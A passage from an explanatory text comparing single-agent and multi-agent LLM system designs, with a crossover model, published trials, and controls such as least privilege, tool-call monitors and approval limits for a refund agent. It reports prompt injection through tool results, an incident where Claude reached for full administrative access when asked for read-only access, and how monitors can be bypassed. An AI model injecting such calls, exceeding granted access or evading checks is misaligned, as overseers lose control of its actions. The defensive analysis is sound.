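- **c₀** is the length of the task statement in tokens.
- **k** is the number of tokens that each step adds to the context.
- **s** is the length of the note from which a new agent starts.
- **g₀** is the base loss, which a step would have with an empty context.
- **λ** is the extra loss on a step for each token in the context.
- **h** is the handoff loss each time one agent takes over from another.

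At step t, a single agent has c₀ + kt tokens in its context. An agent that handles only that step has c₀ + s + k. The fresh agent therefore avoids a loss of λ(k(t − 1) − s), but the handoff costs h. The first step needs no handoff, so the comparison runs from step 2 to step L. The values of t − 1 over those steps add up to L(L − 1)/2, which makes the total advantage of single-step agents

D(L) = (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h)

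This is positive when L is greater than 2(h + λs)/(λk). The first task length at which single-step agents win, called the crossover, is therefore

L* = floor(2(h + λs)/(λk)) + 1

where floor means rounding down to a whole number. (If the formula gives 1, the crossover is 2, since a one-step task can't be divided.) A large handoff loss moves the crossover later. Steeper context degradation or faster growth of the context brings it forward.

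Anchan and Sen illustrate this with a ledger that has a 1,000-token task statement. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, and each note is 300 tokens long. They set the base loss to 0.002, λ to 0.000005 and h to 0.02, so each handoff reduces the chance of success by about 2%. With these values, 2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 is 21.5, so the crossover is 22 steps.

The following success rates are calculations from those chosen values, not measurements:

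| Transactions | One agent | Single-step agents | Agents with five steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% | 68% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

Single-step agents do badly on short ledgers because they need a handoff after every transaction. The best number of steps per agent on a long task is about √(2h/(λk)), which here is 4.5. Anchan and Sen advise using one agent for ledgers of up to 21 transactions, but that holds only if the alternative is single-step agents. With the same values, agents that handle five steps each start to outperform a single agent at eight transactions, though by only half a percentage point at first.

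Even the best of these designs fails on five of six ledgers with 100 transactions. Dividing the work slows the accumulation of errors but doesn't correct them. The calculation treats failures at different steps as independent and counts the whole ledger as failed if any step fails.

### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then tested whether measured values could identify the better design. They generated 100 ledgers at each of three lengths, with 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and gave the same ledgers to both systems. Some transactions gave only the reference number of an earlier one. For instance, an entry might reverse a deposit from up to twelve steps back, and the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note.

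The single agent worked through each ledger in one growing conversation. In the other system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note of up to about 300 tokens with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both systems used gpt-oss-20b with the same cap on reasoning per step.

The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when its context was under 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was over 36,000. The rise was far steeper than in the pilot, where the extra text was irrelevant and the model could ignore it. To measure handoff loss, Anchan and Sen stopped separate runs after twelve transactions and continued each twice, once with the full history and once from a note. They used both measurements to calculate how often each system should succeed, and put the crossover for five-step agents at ten transactions.

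| Transactions | Calculated: one agent / five-step agents | Observed: one agent / five-step agents | Final balance correct: one agent / five-step agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% / 61% | 50% / 69% | 49% / 64% |
| 50 | 1% / 27% | 6% / 24% | 4% / 18% |
| 100 | 0% / 7% | 0% / 11% | 0% / 10% |

The calculated and observed success rates exclude percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. The five-step agents succeeded more often than the single agent at every ledger length, and their success rate was always within nine percentage points of the calculated rate. They also read far fewer tokens on long ledgers. At 100 transactions, they read 0.2 million tokens per ledger, while the single agent read about 2 million because it reread its whole history at every step.

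This is encouraging for the theory, but it is one small model on one task. The shortest ledgers had twice as many transactions as the calculated crossover, so nobody has seen the single agent do better below it. The crossover is uncertain, with a range of about 6 to 27 transactions. The estimate of handoff loss, 0.036, is even less certain, with a 95% interval from below zero to 0.18. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after all the runs were complete, so these were not strictly predictions.

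The task also suited division because the designers knew exactly what information the next agent could need. No entry reversed a transaction more than twelve steps back, and the notes listed the last twelve transactions and every open hold. In a refund dispute, the designers wouldn't know in advance what to put in the notes.

Neither system does this task well. On ledgers with 100 transactions, the better one got the final balance right in one case out of ten, while a spreadsheet would get it right every time.

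### Measuring the two costs for another task

A developer can copy the method without building a complete multi-agent system. Runs with a single agent show how the failure rate changes as the context grows. To estimate handoff loss, the developer can stop some runs halfway and finish each one twice, once from the full history and once from a note.

The raw failure rates are misleading. In Anchan and Sen's handoff runs, agents with the full history failed on 5.2% of the transactions that followed, while agents with a medium-length note failed on 2%. The note looked better because it was much shorter, so Anchan and Sen had to account for context length before they could estimate how much the missing information raised the failure rate. Their whole ledger experiment took 40,600 model calls, 27 minutes and about ten dollars, which is cheap enough to measure the effect rather than guess.

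The measurements have to use the same model and definition of failure that the shop will use in production. A newer model may hardly degrade over the length of the task, which would make a single agent suitable for longer jobs. If replies without the required answer line count as failures, the shop may find steep degradation. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the format instruction next to the question would fix this, but they haven't tested it.

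Longer notes help up to a point. In the handoff runs, the estimated loss fell from 0.077 with notes of 137 tokens to 0.015 with notes of 255, but every extra token lengthens the next agent's context. The loss also depends on where the shop divides the work. It can process different customers' refunds in separate contexts and lose almost nothing, because one customer's case rarely depends on another's. Splitting a single dispute halfway through is riskier, since the second agent may need something the customer wrote to the first.

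### Votes and shared errors

Developers can also use extra agents to answer the same question several times. This helps only if the errors vary from run to run. If the shop runs the erratic agent, whose 10% of errors fall at random, nine times on each claim and takes the majority decision, the error rate drops to less than 0.1%. The steady agent's error rate stays at 10% because it repeats the same mistake in all nine runs, and the unanimous vote would make that mistake look especially trustworthy.

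Most models probably fall between the two. In one simple version of Anchan and Sen's model, a common cause makes all the answers right or wrong together with probability ρ, and otherwise they are independent. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, which must be below one half, the error rate of a majority vote approaches ρε as the number of votes grows. With ε at 5.5% and ρ at 0.12, adding votes can't reduce the error rate below about 0.7%. Other patterns of shared error, with the same average error rate and the same correlation between pairs of answers, could leave a limit as high as 3.1%.

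The shop could also spend the same money on letting one agent think for longer. According to Anchan and Sen, a vote among enough agents does better than this if shared errors are rarer than the errors a single agent would still make with unlimited thinking time. Suppose an agent fails 16% of the time with its normal budget and 8% with an unlimited one. In the simple version of the model, voting is then the better use of the money if ρ is below about one half.

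*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of 23 small models, supports the idea that much of debate's benefit comes from generating repeated answers. Debate raised accuracy by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points over a single answer on three sets of questions, and nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. But on one of those sets, separate answers with a similar amount of generated text scored 2.3 points higher than debate. Debate also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, mostly because the agents reread one another's arguments.

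Teams that mixed different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams with a single model. This could be because different models make different mistakes, but a stronger model correcting weaker ones could produce the same result.

An agent that reviews another's work is also less effective when the two make the same errors. If a reviewer would normally catch 80% of errors but shares the other agent's blind spot half the time, it catches only 40%. Anthropic suspected that the manager agent in its office shop had this problem. Anchan and Sen suspect that a reviewer with a fresh context would share fewer errors than an agent rereading its own work, but they haven't measured it. Ordinary code that recomputes the refund amount avoids the problem because it doesn't share the model's blind spots.

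## What side-by-side trials of one agent and several found

The ledger experiment compared two designs on one artificial task with one small model. Other groups have compared single agents with teams on web research, financial analysis, programming and fault-finding, mostly with much larger models. In one comparison the team scored nearly twice as high as the single agent, and in another it scored less than a third as high. The type of task explains much of this spread, and some of it depends on whether the researchers gave the single agent as large a budget as the team.

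### The two posts of June 2025

Yan argued against multi-agent systems using a hypothetical example rather than a measured trial. Suppose someone asks for a copy of the phone game Flappy Bird. A lead agent assigns the background to one subagent (an agent that another agent starts and instructs) and the bird to another. The background might look like Super Mario, and the bird might not move as it should. Giving both subagents the full conversation history would reduce such misunderstandings, but the two pieces could still clash in style because neither subagent sees the other's choices. Yan concluded that agents should share their full traces, and that developers should by default rule out designs in which they don't.

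Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which came out the next day, describes the feature that lets Claude research a question across many sources. A lead agent makes a plan, starts subagents that search in parallel, each in its own context, and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answer by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed to find it.

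The 90.2% gain is relative, and Anthropic doesn't give the two scores behind it. It could be a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. The team probably also used far more tokens, perhaps nearly four times as many as the single agent. In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many.

Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. It analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic says this supports its design, because agents with separate contexts can together use more tokens than fit in one context window. That is a good argument for using several agents when a search is too large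 for one window. For smaller searches, a single agent with four times the tokens might have closed much of the gap with the multi-agent system, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

As LangChain observed, the posts agree that agents can divide up reading more easily than writing. When two agents write code based on conflicting assumptions, the resulting software doesn't fit together, whereas duplicated searches waste money. In Anthropic's system, a single agent writes up the findings. Anthropic also called most coding a poor fit for teams of agents because fewer of its parts can be done in parallel. Yan approved of how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used subagents at the time only to answer questions.

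They still disagreed about shared context. Anthropic's subagents can't see one another's traces, which Yan would rule out, and they ran into the trouble he described. When the lead agent's instructions were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent write fuller instructions, with an objective, an output format, suggested sources and clear boundaries.

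### Several advisers and one writer

Ten months later, Cognition had its own multi-agent systems in production. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still sees little practical use for agents that write in parallel. He reports success with a narrower arrangement in which several agents contribute analysis and one makes the changes.

His best example is code review. Devin writes a change to a program, and a separate agent, Devin Review, inspects it from a clean context, starting with only the change and looking up anything else it needs. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change that Devin missed, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors and security holes. Devin then decides which findings to act on, because it has the user's request.

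Cognition found that having one agent review another's code works best when the two share no context beforehand, which is nearly the opposite of Yan's advice in 2025. He gives two reasons. After hours of work, the coding agent's long context degrades its performance, while the reviewer's context is short. The reviewer also has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it can question an insecure method even if the user requested it.

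These are a company's figures for its own product, and Yan doesn't say how many findings were false alarms, how many bugs the reviewer missed, or how much worse a reviewer with shared context did. The figures still give some support to Anchan and Sen's untested suspicion that a reviewer with a fresh context shares fewer of the author's errors. They also contrast with the result from Anthropic's office shop, where the manager agent was a weak check on the shopkeeper. One likely reason is that a code reviewer can check a claim against the code, whereas the shop's manager had little to go on except the customer's plea.

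Cognition had less success when it let a cheap model, SWE-1.5, consult a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on problems it classed as hard. SWE-1.5 was poor at choosing when to ask and what to ask. Consultation between strong models from different companies went better, although Yan gives no figures. Cognition also sells a manager agent that splits large jobs among child agents. This relaxes the one-writer rule, since the children presumably write code for their own parts. Yan admits that making the results coherent took a lot of work, partly because manager agents relied on their children having information that they had not been given.

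A refund system could follow the same rule. Several agents could search the customer's emails, the courier's records and the returns policy at the same time, but only one could file the refund request.

### Five designs on six kinds of work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much larger comparison at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They have changed their figures between versions, and the latest covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. The researchers used the same prompts and tools throughout and tested five designs:

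- **Single agent:** one agent does everything in one loop.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work and combines the results) directs three others over as many as five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

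These are the average success rates over all the models:

| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many documents | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
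| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | System administration by typed commands | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis is the only benchmark with a large gain, and Minecraft is the only one where every team did much worse than the single agent. The 80.8% gain that people quote from this paper is the relative rise from 34.9% to 63.1% in financial analysis, and the 70% loss is the relative fall from 56.8% to 17% in Minecraft. Averaged over all the benchmarks and team designs, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent.

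The traces suggest why the two extremes differ. To analyse a merger, one agent could read the news, another the company's regulatory filings and a third the likely effect on operations, and the orchestrator could combine their findings. A single agent with the same budget looked at these in turn and made little progress on any of them. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting needed doing. In the crossover model, a three-step job never builds up a long context, so dividing it adds handoff losses without any benefit.

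The budget made this worse because Kim and colleagues capped the total number of turns, so each member of a team had fewer than a lone agent. Without the cap, the teams might have trailed the lone agent by less, though they would have cost more to run. The researchers also didn't tune the prompts for each model. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench they used only 20 tasks, so the score for each model and design is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, and the small differences on those two benchmarks may well be chance.

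Kim and colleagues also used the tokens in the traces to estimate "error amplification", the extra work that coordination failures cause. Counting a single agent as 1, they estimated 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures can't be ratios of failed tasks, because the single agent failed 53% of tasks on average and no team could fail seventeen times as often. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and centralised teams 54%. The orchestrator's checking therefore seems to prevent most of the harm that the independent design causes, but centralised teams still failed about as often as a single agent on average. The independent design also doesn't test voting, because nothing in it picks out the better answer.

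### How far to trust the 45% rule

From these results, Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that extra agents bring diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. If the rule held, a developer could test one agent and know whether adding more is worthwhile.

The statistical evidence for this finding is weaker than they suggest by calling it their most robust. After they allow for having only six benchmarks, their analysis still shows that teams tend to do well on the tasks a single agent does well on. A separate term in their equation measures whether extra agents help less on those tasks, and its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The table also has exceptions. A single agent scored well below 45% on Terminal-Bench, and teams gained almost nothing there. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone and 79% in a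 centralised team.

The full equation also uses the number of tools, the strength of the model and several measures of coordination. It picked the best design for 87% of the held-out combinations, which came from benchmarks already used to fit it. For each of three newer models, again tested on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would do best. For a team with a new kind of task, the 45% figure is a reason to run a trial rather than skip one.

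### Teams designed by software and by an expert

Kim and colleagues designed their teams by hand. Some developers prefer to let software choose the agents, their roles and how they communicate. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six frameworks that do this against the much simpler method of asking one model the same question five times, having it reason step by step, and taking the majority answer. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on science questions, advanced mathematics, software faults and web research.

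Voting mostly did better than the automated teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The teams made a significant gain only on the mathematics, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who pays for many model calls may therefore do better to use them for repeated answers than for an elaborate team. This isn't quite evidence for the single-agent design of earlier sections, because each vote starts from a fresh context.

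The researchers then examined how the teams worked. In a framework called DyLAN, the agents all agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5, so most of the planned discussion never happened. Specialist roles made no useful difference, with accuracy at 53.4% for specialists and 54.4% for identical general assistants. Another framework, AFlow, automatically searches for good designs. Half of the 14 designs it settled on ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is a form of voting.

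The benchmarks may not have suited teams, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built one that should. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The system has to work out when each investor could have reached a target profit, and which investor could have done so first or last. The context is full of irrelevant prices, and each investor's calculations are independent of the others'. Even on this benchmark, the automated frameworks beat voting significantly in only three cases, by 4.3 to 6.6 percentage points, at 1.9 to 5 times the cost.

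A system that the researchers designed themselves raised GPT-5's accuracy from 57.0% with voting to 96.5%, at a similar cost. In this system, one agent turns the question into a structured description. Ordinary Python code then starts a separate chain for each investor, in which one agent extracts the relevant prices and another does the calculation. The code compares the results and picks the winner. With GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 36.1%. GPT-4o, which started at 22.1%, made no substantial gain because it kept making mistakes in retrieval and calculation whatever the design.

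This is the strongest result for dividing work in any of these trials, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of having several agents. The expert's system also shortened each context, fixed the sequence of steps and left the final comparison to code, which in the refund example would mean having code subtract the voucher. A single agent that could use the same code for the final comparison would be a useful baseline. The researchers also wrote the task with this kind of division in mind, so 96.5% indicates what a good design can achieve when a task splits cleanly into separate parts.

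### Fault reports at a network equipment maker

Unlike most benchmarks, *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of some of the people who have to use the output. Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, tests its devices every night. When a test fails, engineers search the logs of several machines to find out whether the fault lies in the product, the test software or the test environment. The researchers built two systems to do the first round of this work, both with GPT-5.4 and the same data and types of tool. One was a single agent that did everything, and the other was an orchestrator directing four subagents, which fetched the test details, identified the devices, read the logs and wrote the report.

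In the trial, each system ran 30 times on each of two real failures, for 120 runs in all. A separate model grouped the reports by stated cause to measure consistency.

| | Single agent | Orchestrator and four subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Time per report | about 40 seconds | about 130 seconds |
| Cost per report | about 0.75 Swedish kronor | 1.5 to 1.75 Swedish kronor |
| Consistency of the stated cause | higher on both failures | lower on both failures |
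| Practitioners' ratings | higher on the first failure | higher on the second failure |

Six practitioners rated one report from each system on each failure. The median usefulness rating was 1.5 points higher for the single agent on the first failure and 2 points higher for the team on the second. In discussion, the practitioners mostly saw no systematic difference between the two systems. Jansson and colleagues recommend starting with a single agent, which is sensible given that finding and the fact that the team costs twice as much.

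Two failures is a small sample, however, and each practitioner saw only one of the 30 reports from each group, so the split in ratings may reflect which reports the researchers chose. Nobody had independently established the true causes, so the more consistent system may have repeated the same wrong diagnosis more often. The team of agents also used prompts that the researchers had first written for the single agent and then divided up. It sometimes produced invalid log queries or set off the cloud provider's security filter. A team with prompts written for it might have done better.

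### What the extra agents cost

At Westermo, the single agent used more tokens than the team but cost half as much. It kept rereading the same growing context, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed for the same customer (cached text). The team spent more on new input and output, which have higher rates. So a developer can't compare the cost of two designs by counting tokens alone.

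In Kim and colleagues' trials, the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as the centralised team and five times as many as the hybrid. The single agent and the centralised team had almost the same average success rate, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. This seems to conflict with the researchers' statement that they matched the budgets, unless those budgets covered the agents' reasoning but not their messages to one another.

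Adding more agents seldom lowers the total cost of a job. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in trials where agents built applications, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents. But the total number of tokens, which the customer pays for, kept rising as the researchers added more agents.

The effect on time varied. Anthropic cut the time for complex research by up to 90% when it let subagents search in parallel and use several tools at once. Westermo's team of agents was slower than the single agent, presumably because its subagents had to wait for one another. For example, an agent can't read a device's logs before it knows which device was in the test.

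Whether the extra spending is worthwhile also depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a single agent completes 35% of financial analyses at $1 each and a team completes 63% at $4 each. The percentages are close to the finance results above, but the prices are invented. The single agent costs about $2.90 per completed analysis and the team about $6.30. But if every failure is noticed and an employee has to redo the analysis for $50, the average cost per analysis is $33.50 with the single agent and $22.50 with the team.

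### Whether better models make division unnecessary

Some builders expect the choice between one agent and several to stop mattering as models improve. A stronger model often outperforms a better-designed team of agents. In Jwalapuram and colleagues' trials, GPT-5 with voting reliably outperformed the most sophisticated teams of GPT-4o agents while using less than half as many tokens. Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 gave a larger improvement than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

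This shows that a better model is often a better purchase than more agents. To show that division has become unnecessary, someone would have to compare one agent and a team that both use the better model. Kim and colleagues did so on BrowseComp-Plus with three models that were newer than those in the main trial:

| Model | Single agent | Best of four team designs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
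| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

Picking the best of four designs after seeing the results makes the teams look better than they are, and a three-point difference on about a hundred questions could easily be luck. The 14-point gains with the two Gemini models are harder to dismiss. The expert's design for the share-price task shows a similar pattern, since it helped GPT-5 most and GPT-4o hardly at all. A model has to be good enough to do its own part before dividing the work can help.

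Yan's change of mind also counts against the claim. He attributes it partly to better models, which are now better at recognizing their own limits and writing summaries for their collaborators. So better models reduce handoff loss as well as context degradation. In Anchan and Sen's formula, the crossover depends on the ratio between the two. If a new model halves both, the crossover stays at the same number of steps, although the better design has a smaller advantage.

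The claim is bound to come true in one way, because a single agent that already succeeds 95% of the time leaves a team of agents at most five percentage points to gain, and few companies would pay several times as much for that. Single agents reach that point task by task. The newest model in any of these controlled comparisons was GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones. A developer who divided a task among several agents a year ago because one couldn't manage it should try a single agent again.

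### Success scores and explanations

Nearly all of these trials score whether the final result was right. None measures how long a developer takes to find out why a run went wrong, or whether an auditor could tell afterwards who or what had approved an action. Kim and colleagues sorted the errors in their traces into categories. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, appeared in 1.8% of cases with the centralised design and 12.4% with the hybrid. These rates show how often working together introduces a new kind of error, but not how long those errors take to trace, and even a rare one may take days.

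The Westermo study comes closest, because its practitioners judged reports explaining faults in network equipment. They found the log extracts useful even when they rejected the proposed cause, but warned that a plausible but wrong explanation can lead an engineer to look in the wrong place. Nobody asked them to explain a mistake made by the agents themselves.

The trials also mostly report average success rather than pass^k, and they mainly vary the number of agents. A trial of control points would have to compare the same agent with and without a check on its actions, and count the harmful actions carried out in each case.

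A shop that is already comparing two refund systems could collect some of the missing evidence with little extra work. It could give ten failed runs from each system to developers who built neither, and time how long they take to identify the step that caused the wrong refund. Someone would first have to establish which step caused each failure, for instance by introducing the faults deliberately.

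## Placing fixed steps, checks and approvals around the model

Trials that compare one agent with several show little about what happens when an agent tries to do something it shouldn't. The shop has to handle that with either design. Suppose it chooses a single refund agent that can look up orders, search the policy, write to the customer and file a refund request. The shop must decide which steps the model shouldn't control, what the agent may read and change, what to check before a refund is paid, when to ask an employee, and what to do if no employee answers.

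### Which steps become ordinary code

A step belongs in code if the shop can write a rule that gives the right answer every time. Such steps include counting the days since delivery, subtracting the voucher and checking for an earlier refund on the same order. The shop can't write such a rule for deciding whether a cracked water tank counts as damage in transit, so the model makes that decision. Some steps need both code and a model. If the customer first complained in an email on day 28 but only opened a claim on day 34, a model has to find the email before code can compare the dates.

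Moving a step into code makes its results consistent and adds almost no delay, but it also makes the step less flexible. Code can't handle a customer who wants a new tank plus $30, unless the shop programs it to send every request that doesn't fit to an employee. Code can also repeat a mistake. If a programmer accidentally subtracts vouchers twice, the shop underpays every customer who used one until somebody notices. Such an error is easy to reproduce and fix, but it can affect many people first.

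The shop must also decide how much of the sequence of steps to fix in advance. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) describes a system that helps doctors' offices get insurers to approve treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but an agent decides how to do each step. The refund agent could likewise decide how to investigate a complaint, as long as code always calculates the amount and applies the approval limit afterwards.

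### Google's rebuild of a sales agent

*Production-Ready AI Agents* (Sala, Badish and Guan, 2026) describes a rebuild at Google that shows what such a change involves, but not how much it helps. The prototype, Titanium, researched a company and drafted a sales email to it. It was one long Python script that worked through its tasks in a loop. If one task failed, perhaps because an outside service timed out, the whole run stalled without reporting an error. Titanium could use only the 12 customer case studies written into its code, and its prompts spelled out the output format at length.

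The new version uses five agents in a fixed order to research the company, plan a search, find case studies, select the best ones and draft the email. Code checks the agents' outputs against a schema, which defines the fields an output must contain. A separate program collects case studies from Google Cloud's website into a searchable index. The framework also records traces, sets time limits and retries failed calls after increasingly long pauses.

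Sala and colleagues conclude that specialised agents with narrow tasks are more reliable than one model with a huge prompt. They may be right, but they give no success rate, cost or response time for either version. The old script also wasn't a single agent in the sense debated here, because code fixed the order of its steps too. The team made all its changes at once, so it is unclear whether dividing the work helped or whether time limits and more case studies would have been enough. Google has a commercial interest in the answer because the rebuild runs on services it sells.

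Format checks, including this schema, can't establish that the content is correct. Code can guarantee that the email drafter receives a company name and a list of problems, but not that the company has those problems. In the refund system, an answer of "yes, under clause 7" passes a format check even if clause 7 is about late deliveries and doesn't apply to the request.

### What the agent may read and change

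Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the permissions its job requires. The refund agent needs to read one customer's order and messages, and the returns policy. It doesn't need other customers' orders or the payment service's password, which the shop can give to the payment code alone. An agent that makes a mistake, or that a customer has manipulated, can then request a wrong refund but can't pay it out itself.

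The shop can't rely on the agent to request only the access it needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it. The companies that Pan and colleagues interviewed restrict agents in several ways. One agent investigates outages but can only write reports for engineers. Another has the same permissions as the employee using it.

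Narrow permissions take work to maintain. If the shop wants the agent to check a courier's tracking site, somebody must grant access first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent can do little damage, also take work because developers must configure each new capability. Busy people tend to grant too much instead. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for shell commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything.

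Even narrow permissions don't prevent an agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to use. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. Attackers can also cause misuse by hiding instructions in a tool's results. In the tests of this attack in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), some of the resulting malicious calls use the same function as the user's real task, so a list of tools that permits the task also permits those calls. The shop therefore also needs rules about the details of each call, such as paying only the card used to buy the machine.

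### Checking a call before it runs

The shop should treat a refund request from the model as untrusted input. Code can confirm that the order belongs to this customer, that the cited clause applies to this kind of product and that the amount matches the order record. Many developers leave such checks out. Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 possible security flaws, 64% of them in tools that accept a model's output without validating it.

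A more general solution is a control point that intercepts every tool call. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, built one that works with 14 common agent frameworks. Software attached to the agent watches the model's replies. When a reply contains a tool request, the software pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and inputs to a separate server, which handles the request in three stages:

1. It extracts all the text from the inputs, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If there is too much to extract, it marks the call as suspicious.
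2. It compares the text with 22 patterns that suggest an attack or a leak, such as a command smuggled into a database query or a path to a password file.
3. It tests the call against rules that the organisation has written.

The server then allows, blocks or holds the call.

In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to reply, so users wouldn't notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set compiled by Yuan and colleagues. It also raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries that used "or" in their conditions, which is also a common sign of an attack.

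This is good evidence that such a check can be fast, but much weaker evidence that it catches most attacks. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%. The researchers instead drew them from documented techniques, and they accept that new variants may get through. Two of Aegis's three authors also worked on the paper by Nian and colleagues, who cite these results and acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools. The false-alarm rate will also vary with the job. At 1.2%, an agent that makes four tool calls on each of a thousand daily claims would set off about 48 false alarms a day, and more if its normal queries contain "or".

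For the shop, a bigger problem is that a $2,000 refund on a $200 coffee machine matches none of the 22 patterns. The shop could add a rule that caps the sum in any request, but it would need code that looks up the order to catch a $200 refund on a $50 kettle. Aegis also can't stop a call that bypasses its software. If the agent can write and run its own programs, one of them could contact the payment service directly, so the shop still has to keep the payment password where the agent can't access it.

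*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a similar system with 170 rules, which consults a model when a case is ambiguous. The rules gave the right verdict on 95% of 300 test cases written by the system's developers. Models can judge things that rules can't, but they are slower. In the tests for *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a checking model took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent. That check would add about 16 seconds to a ten-step refund. A second checking model took only 0.15 seconds per step, but it answered just "safe" or "unsafe", so a person reviewing a blocked step would get no explanation.

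### Which refunds need an employee's approval

The shop's $100 limit prevents large mistakes from going through unseen. It also takes up employees' time and makes some customers wait. The wait is usually acceptable for refunds, but it wouldn't be for an agent that talks to customers on the phone. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond.

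A limit on each request is easy to get around, even by accident. With a $100 limit, an agent can still refund $180 for the same coffee machine by filing two $90 requests. Code should therefore apply the limit to the total the shop has given the customer for that order, including vouchers and store credit.

The other weakness is that people approve requests without reading them. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which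 a model classifies each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment. The testers were also in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work. The fall from 17% to 5% is more worrying for the shop, because its employees will also see long runs of harmless requests. People do seem to pay more attention to bigger and rarer decisions, as users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents.

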